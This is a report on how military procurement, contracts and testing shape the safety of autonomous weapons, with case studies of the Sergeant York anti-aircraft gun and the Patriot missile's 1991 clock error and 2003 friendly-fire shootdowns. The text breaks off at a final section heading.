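# How procurement and testing affect the safety of autonomous weapons

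## How a weapon is bought, tested and approved

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, and includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. An attack drone (an uncrewed aircraft that destroys its target by crashing into it) is autonomous if its software chooses which vehicle to hit, but not if a pilot steers it all the way in. Decision-support software is also excluded, because it proposes targets to people and does not fire.

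Governments buy most of these weapons, and the software in them, from companies. Procurement is how a military specifies, contracts for, tests and accepts what it buys. It has a poor record even with ordinary weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, put Pentagon weapon buying on its list of high-risk government activities in 1990, and it was still there in June 2026 (GAO 2026).

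Buying and testing may largely determine whether an autonomous weapon behaves safely, because the vendor (the company that supplies the weapon or its software) builds what the contract asks for, and testers find the faults they look for. Or the harm may come from problems that a better contract would do little to fix, such as a commander sending a sound weapon to the wrong place, outdated intelligence, or technology that nobody yet knows how to make dependable.

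In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argue that procurement matters a great deal because militaries often settle design questions during the purchase, including how people will oversee the system and what tests it must pass. They relied on policy documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and did not study accident records. Their work is therefore good evidence of when militaries make these decisions, but weaker evidence of how often the decisions lead to harm.

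A weapon is reliable if it works as specified, safe if it does not harm the wrong people, and trustworthy if its users have good grounds to rely on it. If a drone is specified to attack "vehicles" and attacks 99 of every 100 it sees, it is reliable but unsafe, because it would also attack civilian buses. A drone could also be reliable and safe but not trustworthy, if the soldiers who launch it have no evidence of either. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for "calibrated trust", because some operators rely on a machine too much and others too little, and the same person's reliance varies over time.

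### One drone, six phases

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, exploring suppliers and inviting tenders, evaluating and selecting, managing the contract and its deliveries, and conducting a review. For example, an army might go through these phases to buy an attack drone meant to fly to an area, recognise armoured vehicles through its camera and dive on one by itself.

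The army starts with a need. Enemy jamming keeps cutting the radio link to its piloted drones, so it wants one that can finish an attack on its own. Ukraine adopted AI-enabled drones for this reason. Problems can start at this stage if nobody asks where the drone will fly, because stopping tanks in a suburb is a different need from stopping them on an empty plain. Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask whether something without AI would meet the need. They also warn that working closely with suppliers could let industry define the army's needs.

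Next, engineers turn the need into measurable requirements. Suppose they require the drone to recognise 90% of tanks at 500 metres but set no limit on how often it may mistake a tractor for a tank. A vendor can then reach 90% by making the software more likely to label any object a tank. A requirement to detect targets "as well as humans" sounds more prudent but is harder to test. The Department of Defense asks whether this means the best human or the average one, and at peak or ordinary performance. If the engineers leave out a requirement at this stage, the army will struggle to add it later.

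Then the army invites tenders. A short deadline favours companies that already have a product, trained on whatever pictures they had. If the army does not ask to see those pictures in the invitation, bidders will assume that they can keep them secret. The Department of Defense suggests that buyers might in some cases invite bids at several levels of data sharing, which would at least show them what each level costs.

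When choosing a weapon, the army compares prices and watches a demonstration. A drone that performs well against parked tanks in June sunshine may do badly against muddy ones under netting in November. Demanding an assurance from a vendor does not verify it. Goussac and Boulanin insist that the state have its own means of checking suppliers' claims, either in-house or through outside evaluators it trusts.

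The signed contract determines what the vendor must deliver and prove, who answers for failures, and what the army will be able to find out about the weapon. For example, a drone might hit the right tank because it has learned to recognise the concrete pad on which the test range parks its tanks. Only a record of the software's decisions would reveal this, and the Department of Defense advises that the buyer will get the instruments for such a record only if the contract requires them. Once deliveries start, each month of delay makes it more tempting to accept a batch with known faults.

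The last step is review, when the army assesses how the drone has performed and considers what to buy next. An attack drone destroys itself and much of the evidence of how it performed. Unless units report strikes on the wrong targets and someone passes those reports to the vendor, the next batch will have the same faults.

With software, these phases usually overlap and repeat, so an army may be writing requirements for version three while it tests version two and fights with version one.

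### What the contract rewards

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the government pays an agreed sum, whatever the work costs the vendor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.2*, part of the US rulebook for government buying, describes this as maximum risk for the contractor and maximum incentive to control costs. It recommends these contracts where the buyer can give reasonably definite specifications. If a drone's specification leaves out tractors, the incentive to control costs discourages the vendor from testing how the drone handles them, because every extra week of testing reduces the vendor's profit and the vendor earns nothing by finding a fault that the specification does not mention.

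Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the vendor's allowable costs up to a ceiling. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* reserves this form for cases where an agency cannot define the work, or estimate its cost, well enough to fix a price, as is true of much new military AI. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts are at the far end of the range of contract types. The regulation describes the contractor as having minimal responsibility for costs, and the profit is fixed. A vendor on these terms can afford to test and redesign but has little reason to economise. When the bill grows too large, the buyer looks for something to cut, and testing is an easy target because it comes late in the schedule.

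An other transaction agreement is a US contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that the two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, which may attract companies that find the usual government terms too slow and costly. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The government gets data rights or a cost audit only if an official writes them into the agreement. A company that wins its agreement in competition and completes the prototype can go on to production without competing again, which gives it an incentive to make the prototype look good in demonstrations.

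It is less certain whether the form of contract changes the weapon. GAO looked at 18 weapon programmes that had used these agreements, but does not generalise from them. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts, and officials said one reason was to get better insight into the vendor's costs. Another of the 18, an Army howitzer, was cancelled because its new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributes that to immature technology, not to the agreement. Pentagon officials told the auditors that a well-written agreement cannot make up for a poorly planned purchase, which seems right.

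The choice of contract is separate from the choice of buying route. The rapid prototyping pathway, part of what the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition, skips many steps of a normal weapons programme and aims to demonstrate a capability in an operational environment within five years. Officials can use this pathway with an ordinary contract or with an "other transaction" agreement.

### Tests, certificates and lawyers

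Developmental testing takes place during design. The vendor and the programme office usually run it to find and fix faults. For the drone, this means showing the recognition software thousands of images, flying the drone against mock vehicles, and changing the software when it makes mistakes. The people who find a fault at this stage are often the people who must pay for it or explain the delay, which is one reason to have someone else test the weapon again.

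In operational testing, ordinary soldiers who are tired and short of time launch a drone against a realistic opponent, and testers see whether it works in combat conditions. In the United States, the operational test office, an independent overseer inside the Pentagon, supervises these tests for the programmes on its oversight list. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

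Certification is a formal statement by an authority that a system meets a standard, such as that an aircraft is fit to fly. It can be no better than the standard, and it covers only a particular version of the product. When the vendor retrains the drone's software on new images, somebody has to judge whether the old approval still holds. The Department of Defense expects this judgement to become a burden in itself if retraining is frequent.

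An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. Engineers call it a safety case when the claims concern safety. One claim might be that the drone will attack a civilian vehicle less than once in 1,000 sorties over farmland. The evidence might be flight trials, simulations and records of the training images. The argument then has to include reasons why trials over one farm in June can represent all farmland in every season, and a sceptical reader should question that step first. The method is attractive because it can use evidence other than tests. Mathematical proof of how software will behave is one example, but for learned software it was still largely a research topic when the Department of Defense wrote its guidebook in early 2025.

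Lawyers assess whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon at all. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". As Goussac and Boulanin point out, the treaty does not define "new", so it is unclear whether a drone needs a second review after it is retrained. The lawyers also need error rates from the testers, because without them they can hardly judge whether a drone can tell an army truck from a farmer's.

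### Five routes from buying to behaviour

A purchase can affect how a weapon behaves through what the buyer specifies, what it pays for, who tests the weapon, who may reject it, and who may change its software later. All five routes existed for guns and aircraft, but machine learning makes each one harder to use. To build a system that recognises tanks, developers train a model on many labelled pictures, correcting it until it rarely errs, instead of writing rules. A vision model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and engineers generally cannot tell what any one of them does.

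A specification can list the pressures a gun barrel must withstand, but not every scene a weapon's camera may encounter, and a small change in the image can produce a very different output. Typical and worst-case behaviour are also less closely linked in learned systems than in physical ones. The Department of Defense warns that tuning a model for average or peak performance could make its worst behaviour worse. An army that specifies only a high average hit rate may therefore buy a drone with more dangerous lapses.

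Weapons contracts once covered the weapon, its spare parts and its manuals. When a weapon uses a learned model, much of what an evaluator needs is in the training data. Vendors may guard that data as intellectual property, especially the artificial images they generate to fill gaps. A buyer who leaves the data out of the contract to save money will have to test more, with less idea of where to look for failures.

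Testers are short of skilled people, computing power and data, all of which the vendor is more likely to have. Even testers with ample resources could not test everything. The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

The power to refuse may lie with a test director, a certifying authority, a lawyer, the vendor, or the senior officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Traditional programmes give them an opportunity to refuse at each formal gate between phases, but a steady flow of small software deliveries gradually weakens these gates. Under Britain's 2024 procurement model, for example, the military fields a minimum version quickly and improves it in use. Goussac and Boulanin think such cycles could blur responsibility, but could also make it clearer if somebody is accountable at every step.

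Later changes are the easiest of the five to forget. Some suppliers offer AI as a service and update it continuously, usually through the cloud, so soldiers may launch a drone whose software has changed since testers approved it. Freezing the software is a poor remedy, because adversaries' countermeasures can cancel an advantage within months, as Ukraine has found, and because a freeze would stop the vendor from correcting a drone that mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles. A better approach is for the buyer and vendor to agree in advance, in the contract, which changes require which tests.

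### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army decides to launch the drone n times and accept it only if it never fails. Let R be the reliability it wants to show, meaning the probability that a single trial succeeds, and C the confidence it wants to have. A drone whose reliability is exactly R will get through n trials without a failure with probability R × R × R and so on, n times over, or Rⁿ. The army wants to hold the chance of such a lucky pass down to 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

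n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the army rounds the result up. Quality engineers use the same formula to sample factory goods: Jose (2023) gives 22 samples for 90% confidence in 90% reliability. At 95% confidence the numbers climb quickly.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing that a weapon fails a tenth as often takes about ten times as many trials, and if an attack drone must crash to complete a trial, each trial destroys a drone. If the army allows one failure, it needs 46 trials instead of 29 to support a claim of 90% reliability.

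Even a drone that truly succeeds 95% of the time would fail the 29-trial test about three times in four. Vendors know this, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) says developers may already have adjusted their systems to try to pass. In a recognition system, the obvious setting to adjust is the score above which the software declares a target. If the army counts only missed tanks as failures, the vendor can pass the test by lowering that score, but the drone will then mistake more tractors for tanks and attack them.

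The formula also assumes that the samples are independent and identically distributed (*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments*, 2023). Thirty flights over one range on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to thirty, because none of them would reveal a fault that appears only in snow. Failures can also cluster. For road trials of self-driving cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence depends on whether failures occur consecutively, and that one additional failure greatly increases the number of runs needed.

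The product must also stay the same throughout testing. Strictly applied, the formula resets the army's count to zero whenever the vendor retrains the drone. Results from the old version keep some value only if someone can show that the new one resembles it in the ways that matter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers statistical models that predict a new version's reliability from the trend of earlier ones, and concludes that each software version of a self-driving car still needs some road testing.

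Trials must also resemble the conditions of real use, and an enemy will try to make those conditions different with decoys and camouflage. Even trials that match everyday conditions can miss rare events. If a drone met a school bus once in a thousand flights, a representative sample of 299 flights would probably include no school buses. The Department of Defense cautions that for missions that depend on very rare events, data that mirror usual conditions may even be counterproductive.

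The method fails for rare harms even when all its assumptions hold. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence. No army will fly an attack drone nearly that much before accepting it, so armies have to rely partly on simulations, training data and the vendor's development records. The vendor may withhold much of this unless the contract requires it to share.

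## The Sergeant York gun and the creation of independent testing

In the late 1970s the US Army set out to buy an anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its tanks and aim itself. It called the project DIVAD, for division air defense, and later named the gun Sergeant York after a hero of the First World War. The gun had two 40 mm cannons, their radars and a computer on a tank chassis, and a crew of three. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army planned to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion. Ford Aerospace, the car maker's defence subsidiary, had delivered 64 when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985.

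The gun did nearly everything automatically, but a soldier still pulled the trigger, so it was not quite an autonomous weapon. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), an attack on the programme that relies partly on unnamed officials, describes a crew with little to do except switch the gun on and fire when the computer signalled. Soldiers in that position depend on the radar and software almost as much as the users of an autonomous weapon do.

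### What the radar and the computer did

The Army was worried about missile-carrying helicopters that hid behind hills and trees, and about jets that attacked low and fast. Its existing gun, the Vulcan, could do little against either. The Army gave the competing companies 12 firm requirements and a ranked list of 43 more that they could drop to save money, and Ford dropped night vision.

Ford took the gun's radar from the F-16 fighter. It was a Doppler radar, which detects moving objects by the change in frequency of their echoes. This helps it ignore stationary objects such as hills and trees. A hovering helicopter is stationary except for its rotor blades, and in early trials the radar had trouble telling helicopters from trees.

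The computer had to aim the cannons where the aircraft would be when the shells arrived. A jet attacking at 450 knots travels more than 900 metres in four seconds, so shells that take that long to arrive will miss if the pilot turns after they are fired. Lieutenant General James Maloney, who headed the programme, told the Washington Monthly that no computer could handle a target that dodged. One of his aides said the Army had determined that Soviet aircraft would not take evasive action.

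Washington Monthly concluded that the gun's radar could track dodging planes but its computer could not aim at them, and that the computer could aim at hovering helicopters but the radar could not track them. This slightly overstates the problem, since the gun did bring down some helicopters in later tests. But the Army had left one of the hardest targets out of its plans before any company built anything.

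### Production by the calendar

The Army wanted the gun in service within six and a half years of starting the programme in February 1977. It told companies to use proven components, limited its own supervision to a two-day review each quarter, and scheduled a single government test before choosing a winner.

Ford and General Dynamics won contracts for rival prototypes in January 1978 and brought them to a "shoot-off" in June 1980. The Army had planned a 30-day demonstration before the shoot-off but cancelled it because both prototypes were so immature. By the Washington Monthly's count, General Dynamics scored 19 hits and Ford nine, all against drones flying in straight lines, and Ford never hit a drone that represented a plane. The Army still chose Ford. GAO did not question the Army's preference for Ford's gun, but thought it might have been wiser to develop both further before choosing,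 as GAO had recommended in January 1980.

The contract of May 1981 set a fixed price for finishing the design and gave the Army three options, a year apart, to buy guns at fixed prices. The options depended on dates, not on how well the gun performed. In February 1982, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* warned that nobody could yet reliably assess the gun's potential. The Army took up the first option that May and the second in the next fiscal year, which committed it to 146 guns in all. According to the Washington Monthly, the highest-ranking Army official at the board that approved production had earlier overseen the gun's development as a vice president of Ford Aerospace.

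The fixed prices held down the cost to the government, which GAO considered a significant achievement for a weapons programme. But the Army would lose those prices if it waited for test results, and GAO found that officials gave this too much weight.

Under an unusually generous warranty, Ford had to correct at its own expense any defect, even in the design, that kept the gun from meeting its specifications. But the gun had to meet them only in developmental tests, which were run under controlled conditions. If it met every specification in those tests and then failed under realistic battle conditions, Ford owed the Army nothing under the warranty.

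### The tests up to 1984

From November 1981 to January 1982 the Army ran a "check test" to see whether Ford had corrected the faults found in the shoot-off. Ford had not corrected all of them, but officials backed production because the gun met most performance requirements.

A seven-month test of reliability and durability came next. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready, Army testers judged it unsuitable and stopped. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) reported that Ford and the Army's project manager were jointly directing some reliability tests instead, a departure from normal practice. In one durability test, testers planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. They ran out of time after about 3,600 rounds, and breakdowns limited the gun to fewer than 300 miles. Connor (1984), a GAO official testifying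 to a Senate committee, complained that the Army's summary told Congress only that the testers had completed fewer events than planned.

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late, and began testing it with the Army that month. By September, Ford judged that the gun met 18 of 26 contract specifications. The unmet ones included reaction time and the probability of hitting an aircraft that was not manoeuvring. The Army assessed ten other characteristics, such as resistance to jamming, and the gun passed five. Army evaluators told GAO that they were generally pleased.

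Senior Pentagon officials were less pleased, and held back the third production option until the Army had tested the gun more realistically. The five-day "limited test" that followed in the summer of 1984 used three production guns at Fort Bliss, Texas, and led to accusations of fraud. The Washington Monthly reported that the gun could not find a hovering helicopter drone until testers fitted the drone with four reflectors to strengthen its radar echo. The Army explained that Soviet attack helicopters were larger than the drone. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert replied that the reflectors strengthened the echo many times more than the difference in size required.

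Reflectors can be a fair way to make a small drone look like a large helicopter, so the dispute is over how many were justified, and the detailed results were classified. If testers kept adding reflectors until the gun scored a hit, as the magazine describes, the trial could hardly have failed. The magazine also wrote that the only target was a drone that did not manoeuvre and that there was no jamming, but Connor reported that Army testers had seen the gun hit moving targets and track several aircraft at once despite jamming. The testers also noted that the gun was unreliable and had difficulty keeping up with tanks. GAO later called the whole test inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the results too few, which seems a safer conclusion than fraud.

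Two other stories made the gun notorious. In one, it swung its cannons towards a reviewing stand full of officers at Fort Bliss on 4 February 1982. In the other, its radar locked on to a latrine fan. Adam (1987), in *The Sergeant York gun*, cited both when he warned that not everything published about the gun was necessarily true.

The fan story is better supported. The Washington Monthly credited it to Michael Duffy of the trade publication *Defense Week*, and added that Ford officials had phoned to ask him to call it a "building fan" or "exhaust fan". The story is also physically plausible, because fan blades move much as rotor blades do. Later accounts added to it, though. By August 1985 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser* was attributing it to congressional investigators and supposing that the gun had blown the fan to bits.

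### Congress creates a test office

While Ford was building the first production guns, Congress changed who would judge them. The Army, which wanted the gun, also ran its tests and reported the results. Connor told the Senate committee that several Army groups tested each weapon and reported piecemeal, and that nobody was responsible for working out what the combined results meant.

The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent office to oversee operational testing, and Public Law 98-94 established it on 24 September 1983. The office sits under the Secretary of Defense, outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. Under the law, the Pentagon may not decide on full production of a major weapon until the office's director reports to the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The director cannot cancel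 a weapon, so the office's influence depends on reporting independently to people who can, and on having enough staff to examine the tests. Staffing became an issue in 2025, when the Pentagon cut the office's staff.

The law came too late to control the first purchases of the Sergeant York, because the Army had decided on production in May 1982. But in the autumn of 1984 the office's acting head, Brigadier General Michael Hall, briefed Weinberger on the limited test, and Weinberger put off further production until the Army had run a full operational test.

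### Two verdicts on the same trials

The Army first checked production guns against the contract from December 1984 to May 1985. The guns met 141 of the 163 specifications tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. One of the seven endangered the driver, who might have his head out of the hatch and had no audible warning that the turret was turning.

From April to June 1985, the Army tested the gun in mock battles at two sites. This was the first attempt to assess it under realistic battlefield conditions, eight years after the programme began. The gun fell well short on reliability in both tests.

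| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures, power and actuation system | 260 hours | 36 hours |
| Time between failures, whole gun | 37 hours | 21 hours |
| Share of time available for operations | 90% | 64% at most |
| Average time to repair | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

The availability figure leaves out time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork. With these delays included, the Army's test agency estimated that the gun would have been available 33% of the time.

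Whether the gun protected friendly forces was harder to determine. The Army had decided to call it effective if those forces lost 27 to 36% less to air attack than they did with the old Vulcan. Evaluators at an Army experimentation centre thought the 51 valid 30-minute trials were too few, so they gave more weight to the gun's roughly 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft and concluded that it was ineffective. Many of those opportunities came from the same 30-minute trial, however, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Army's test agency reanalysed the trials, excluding some in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat, and found that the gun met the criterion.

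In August 1985, the Army's official position was that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan but ineffective against helicopters hovering beyond its range. GAO implied that the Army's assessments became more favorable as they moved up the chain of command. The Pentagon objected that the first report was only a quick look and that the later evaluators had more and better data.

The operational test office reviewed the same data and agreed that the gun was an improvement on the Vulcan, but found that it did not adequately protect friendly forces and broke down too often to be suitable for combat. The Army and the office disagreed less about the facts than about the standard. The Army compared the new gun with the Vulcan, while the office asked whether the new gun could do its job. In the test, helicopters had attacked from a distance and inflicted heavy losses on the forces the gun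 was defending. The gun's critics needed the test too, since the Washington Monthly had dismissed this danger as theoretical the year before.

Weinberger accepted the test office's evaluation. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) quotes him as calling the gun's advantages over existing weapons "marginal improvements" that were "not worth the additional cost". By then the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985), or $1.9 billion, according to Adam.

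The office was only partly responsible for the cancellation. Other Pentagon officials had already held up the third option, and Congress had refused production money for 1985. As Time reported, Congress would release further funds only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its contract specifications, and it had missed 22 of them. But without the office, the most senior evaluation Weinberger received would have been the Army's, which he could have used to justify continuing the program.

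### How far the purchase was to blame

Ford argued that the gun did what the contract required. That was mostly true, since it met 86% of the specifications tested, but the failures included its reliability and its ability to identify some targets. Ford had a better argument about the helicopters. The Pentagon acknowledged that they had attacked from beyond the range the Army had specified for the gun, and Ford could hardly be blamed for a threat that had grown beyond the requirement.

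The technology was difficult under any contract. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD*, the Army cancelled four generations of air defence weapons of this kind over three decades, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion. GAO concluded that the buying strategy had not caused the gun's technical problems, but GAO could not determine how much each had contributed to the delays.

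GAO compared the Sergeant York with the Multiple Launch Rocket System, an artillery weapon that the Army bought through a similar accelerated competition and fielded in about six years, only four months late. The rockets needed no radar and did not have to hit moving targets. The Army had also set aside time to test production models in operational conditions before approving full production, which the original plan for the Sergeant York did not do. An accelerated purchase can work for a simple weapon, but the Sergeant York was an automated gun that had to find and follow aircraft. Because the Army rushed it, the gun was in its fourth year of production before the Army learned how it would perform in battle.

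Independent testing therefore stopped an unreliable automated weapon before it reached combat, but only after production had begun. This could happen again under the 1983 law, which requires the test office's report before full production but not before the first batches. GAO recommended that, in accelerated programmes, the Army find and resolve major shortcomings before initial production. The Pentagon agreed in general but saw no need for new guidance on technical risk, since similar rules had been in force when it approved the Sergeant York.

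## The Patriot missile system: a clock error in 1991 and friendly fire in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. A battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station, where soldiers watch how the computer classifies each object in the sky. In semi-automatic mode the computer cannot fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so in this mode the Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

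Unlike the Sergeant York, the Patriot was used in two wars against Iraq. In 1991 a battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 US soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery guarding the air base there, never engaged it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the arithmetic in the battery's computer.

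Once the radar has detected a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes only the echoes from a small area, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer loses the object.

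The computer counted time in tenths of a second since its last restart, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100...), much as one third is in decimal. The computer had only 24 bits for the number and cut off the rest, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the error grows to

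3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

A Scud flies more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours. The figure of 687 metres for its shift is based on a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the Scud.

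The slow clock alone should have had almost no effect, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel attributes the failure to an incomplete software update. By his account, programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles added a more accurate way of converting the time, but did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time with the old error from a time without it, and the full error of 0.34 seconds remained.

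### Two weeks' warning

The Army had wanted the Patriot for Europe, where it would shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles and move every few hours to avoid detection. Used this way, it would rarely run long enough for the clock error to matter. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place for long periods, and Scuds flew at more than twice the speed of the targets the Patriot was designed to hit.

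Israeli crews noticed the problem first. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to calculate the 20-hour limit, because they assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for as long as the Israelis did.

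The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a message telling crews to restart every few hours would have removed the error without new software. American crews might also have found the fault themselves if they had recorded how their Patriots performed. The system had no built-in recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

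In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) treats Dhahran as a failure of military purchasing, because the Army's users and the software's developers knew too little about each other. GAO's chronology supports his view that the two groups lacked contact. But an Army office held the Israeli data and wrote the vague message, and a stricter contract with Raytheon, the vendor, would not have changed that.

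Even with a working clock, the Patriot system might not have saved the soldiers. In 1992, GAO found strong evidence for only about 9% of the Scud intercepts the Army had reported, according to Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

### A mode from another weapon

Since the late 1970s, the engineering psychologist John Hawley has studied how soldiers use the Patriot, much of that time for the Army's research laboratory. In his essay *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the vendor's engineers where the automatic mode's logic came from. The engineer said it came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

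Automatic firing made sense for Safeguard because it would have had almost no time to act, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot operates in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly and the computer is much more likely to misidentify something. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for soldiers to manage every step, so crews used the automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the officials who developed the system and its training.

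His warning concerned a well-known problem with automation. An operator who used to identify and engage each target now watches a computer do it, and must step in on the rare occasions when it is wrong. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People do this job badly because their attention drifts when nothing happens for hours, and they stop checking the computer after a long run of correct answers. They also get less practice at the task they may suddenly have to take over.

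More automation can therefore require more training. But after 1991 the Army cut operators' training and put less experienced crews at the controls. Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Two aircraft that looked like missiles

Shortly before 3 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the aircraft down, killing the pilot and navigator.

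The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles mainly by how they flew, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

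The computer also checked for a reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe system (IFF), which answers a coded radio signal automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The aircraft might have answered a second, unencrypted signal, but the Patriot battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying.

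The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". By contrast, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US military investigators attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Both findings can be true, but an air defence system should be able to cope with an aircraft whose IFF has failed.

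After this, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby but leave their computers in automatic mode, apparently to allow a second check before anything fired. On 2 April, Patriot radars near Karbala reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false track caused by radar interference. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptors homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

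The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official version, which differs in two ways. US Central Command concluded that two batteries and their command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre had ordered the launch. Each one's report made the other two more confident. If Hawley is right about the interference, their agreement was weak evidence of a missile, since radars that interfere with one another can all show the same false track. In that case, a better identification friend or foe (IFF) system might not have helped, because there was no aircraft on the false track to reply.

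The full sequence may never be known because, twelve years after Dhahran, the Army still could not count on a record of what its Patriots did. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battery until shortly before the shootdown, found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). Soldiers had often complained to him that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce.

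### Why a missile symbol was weak evidence

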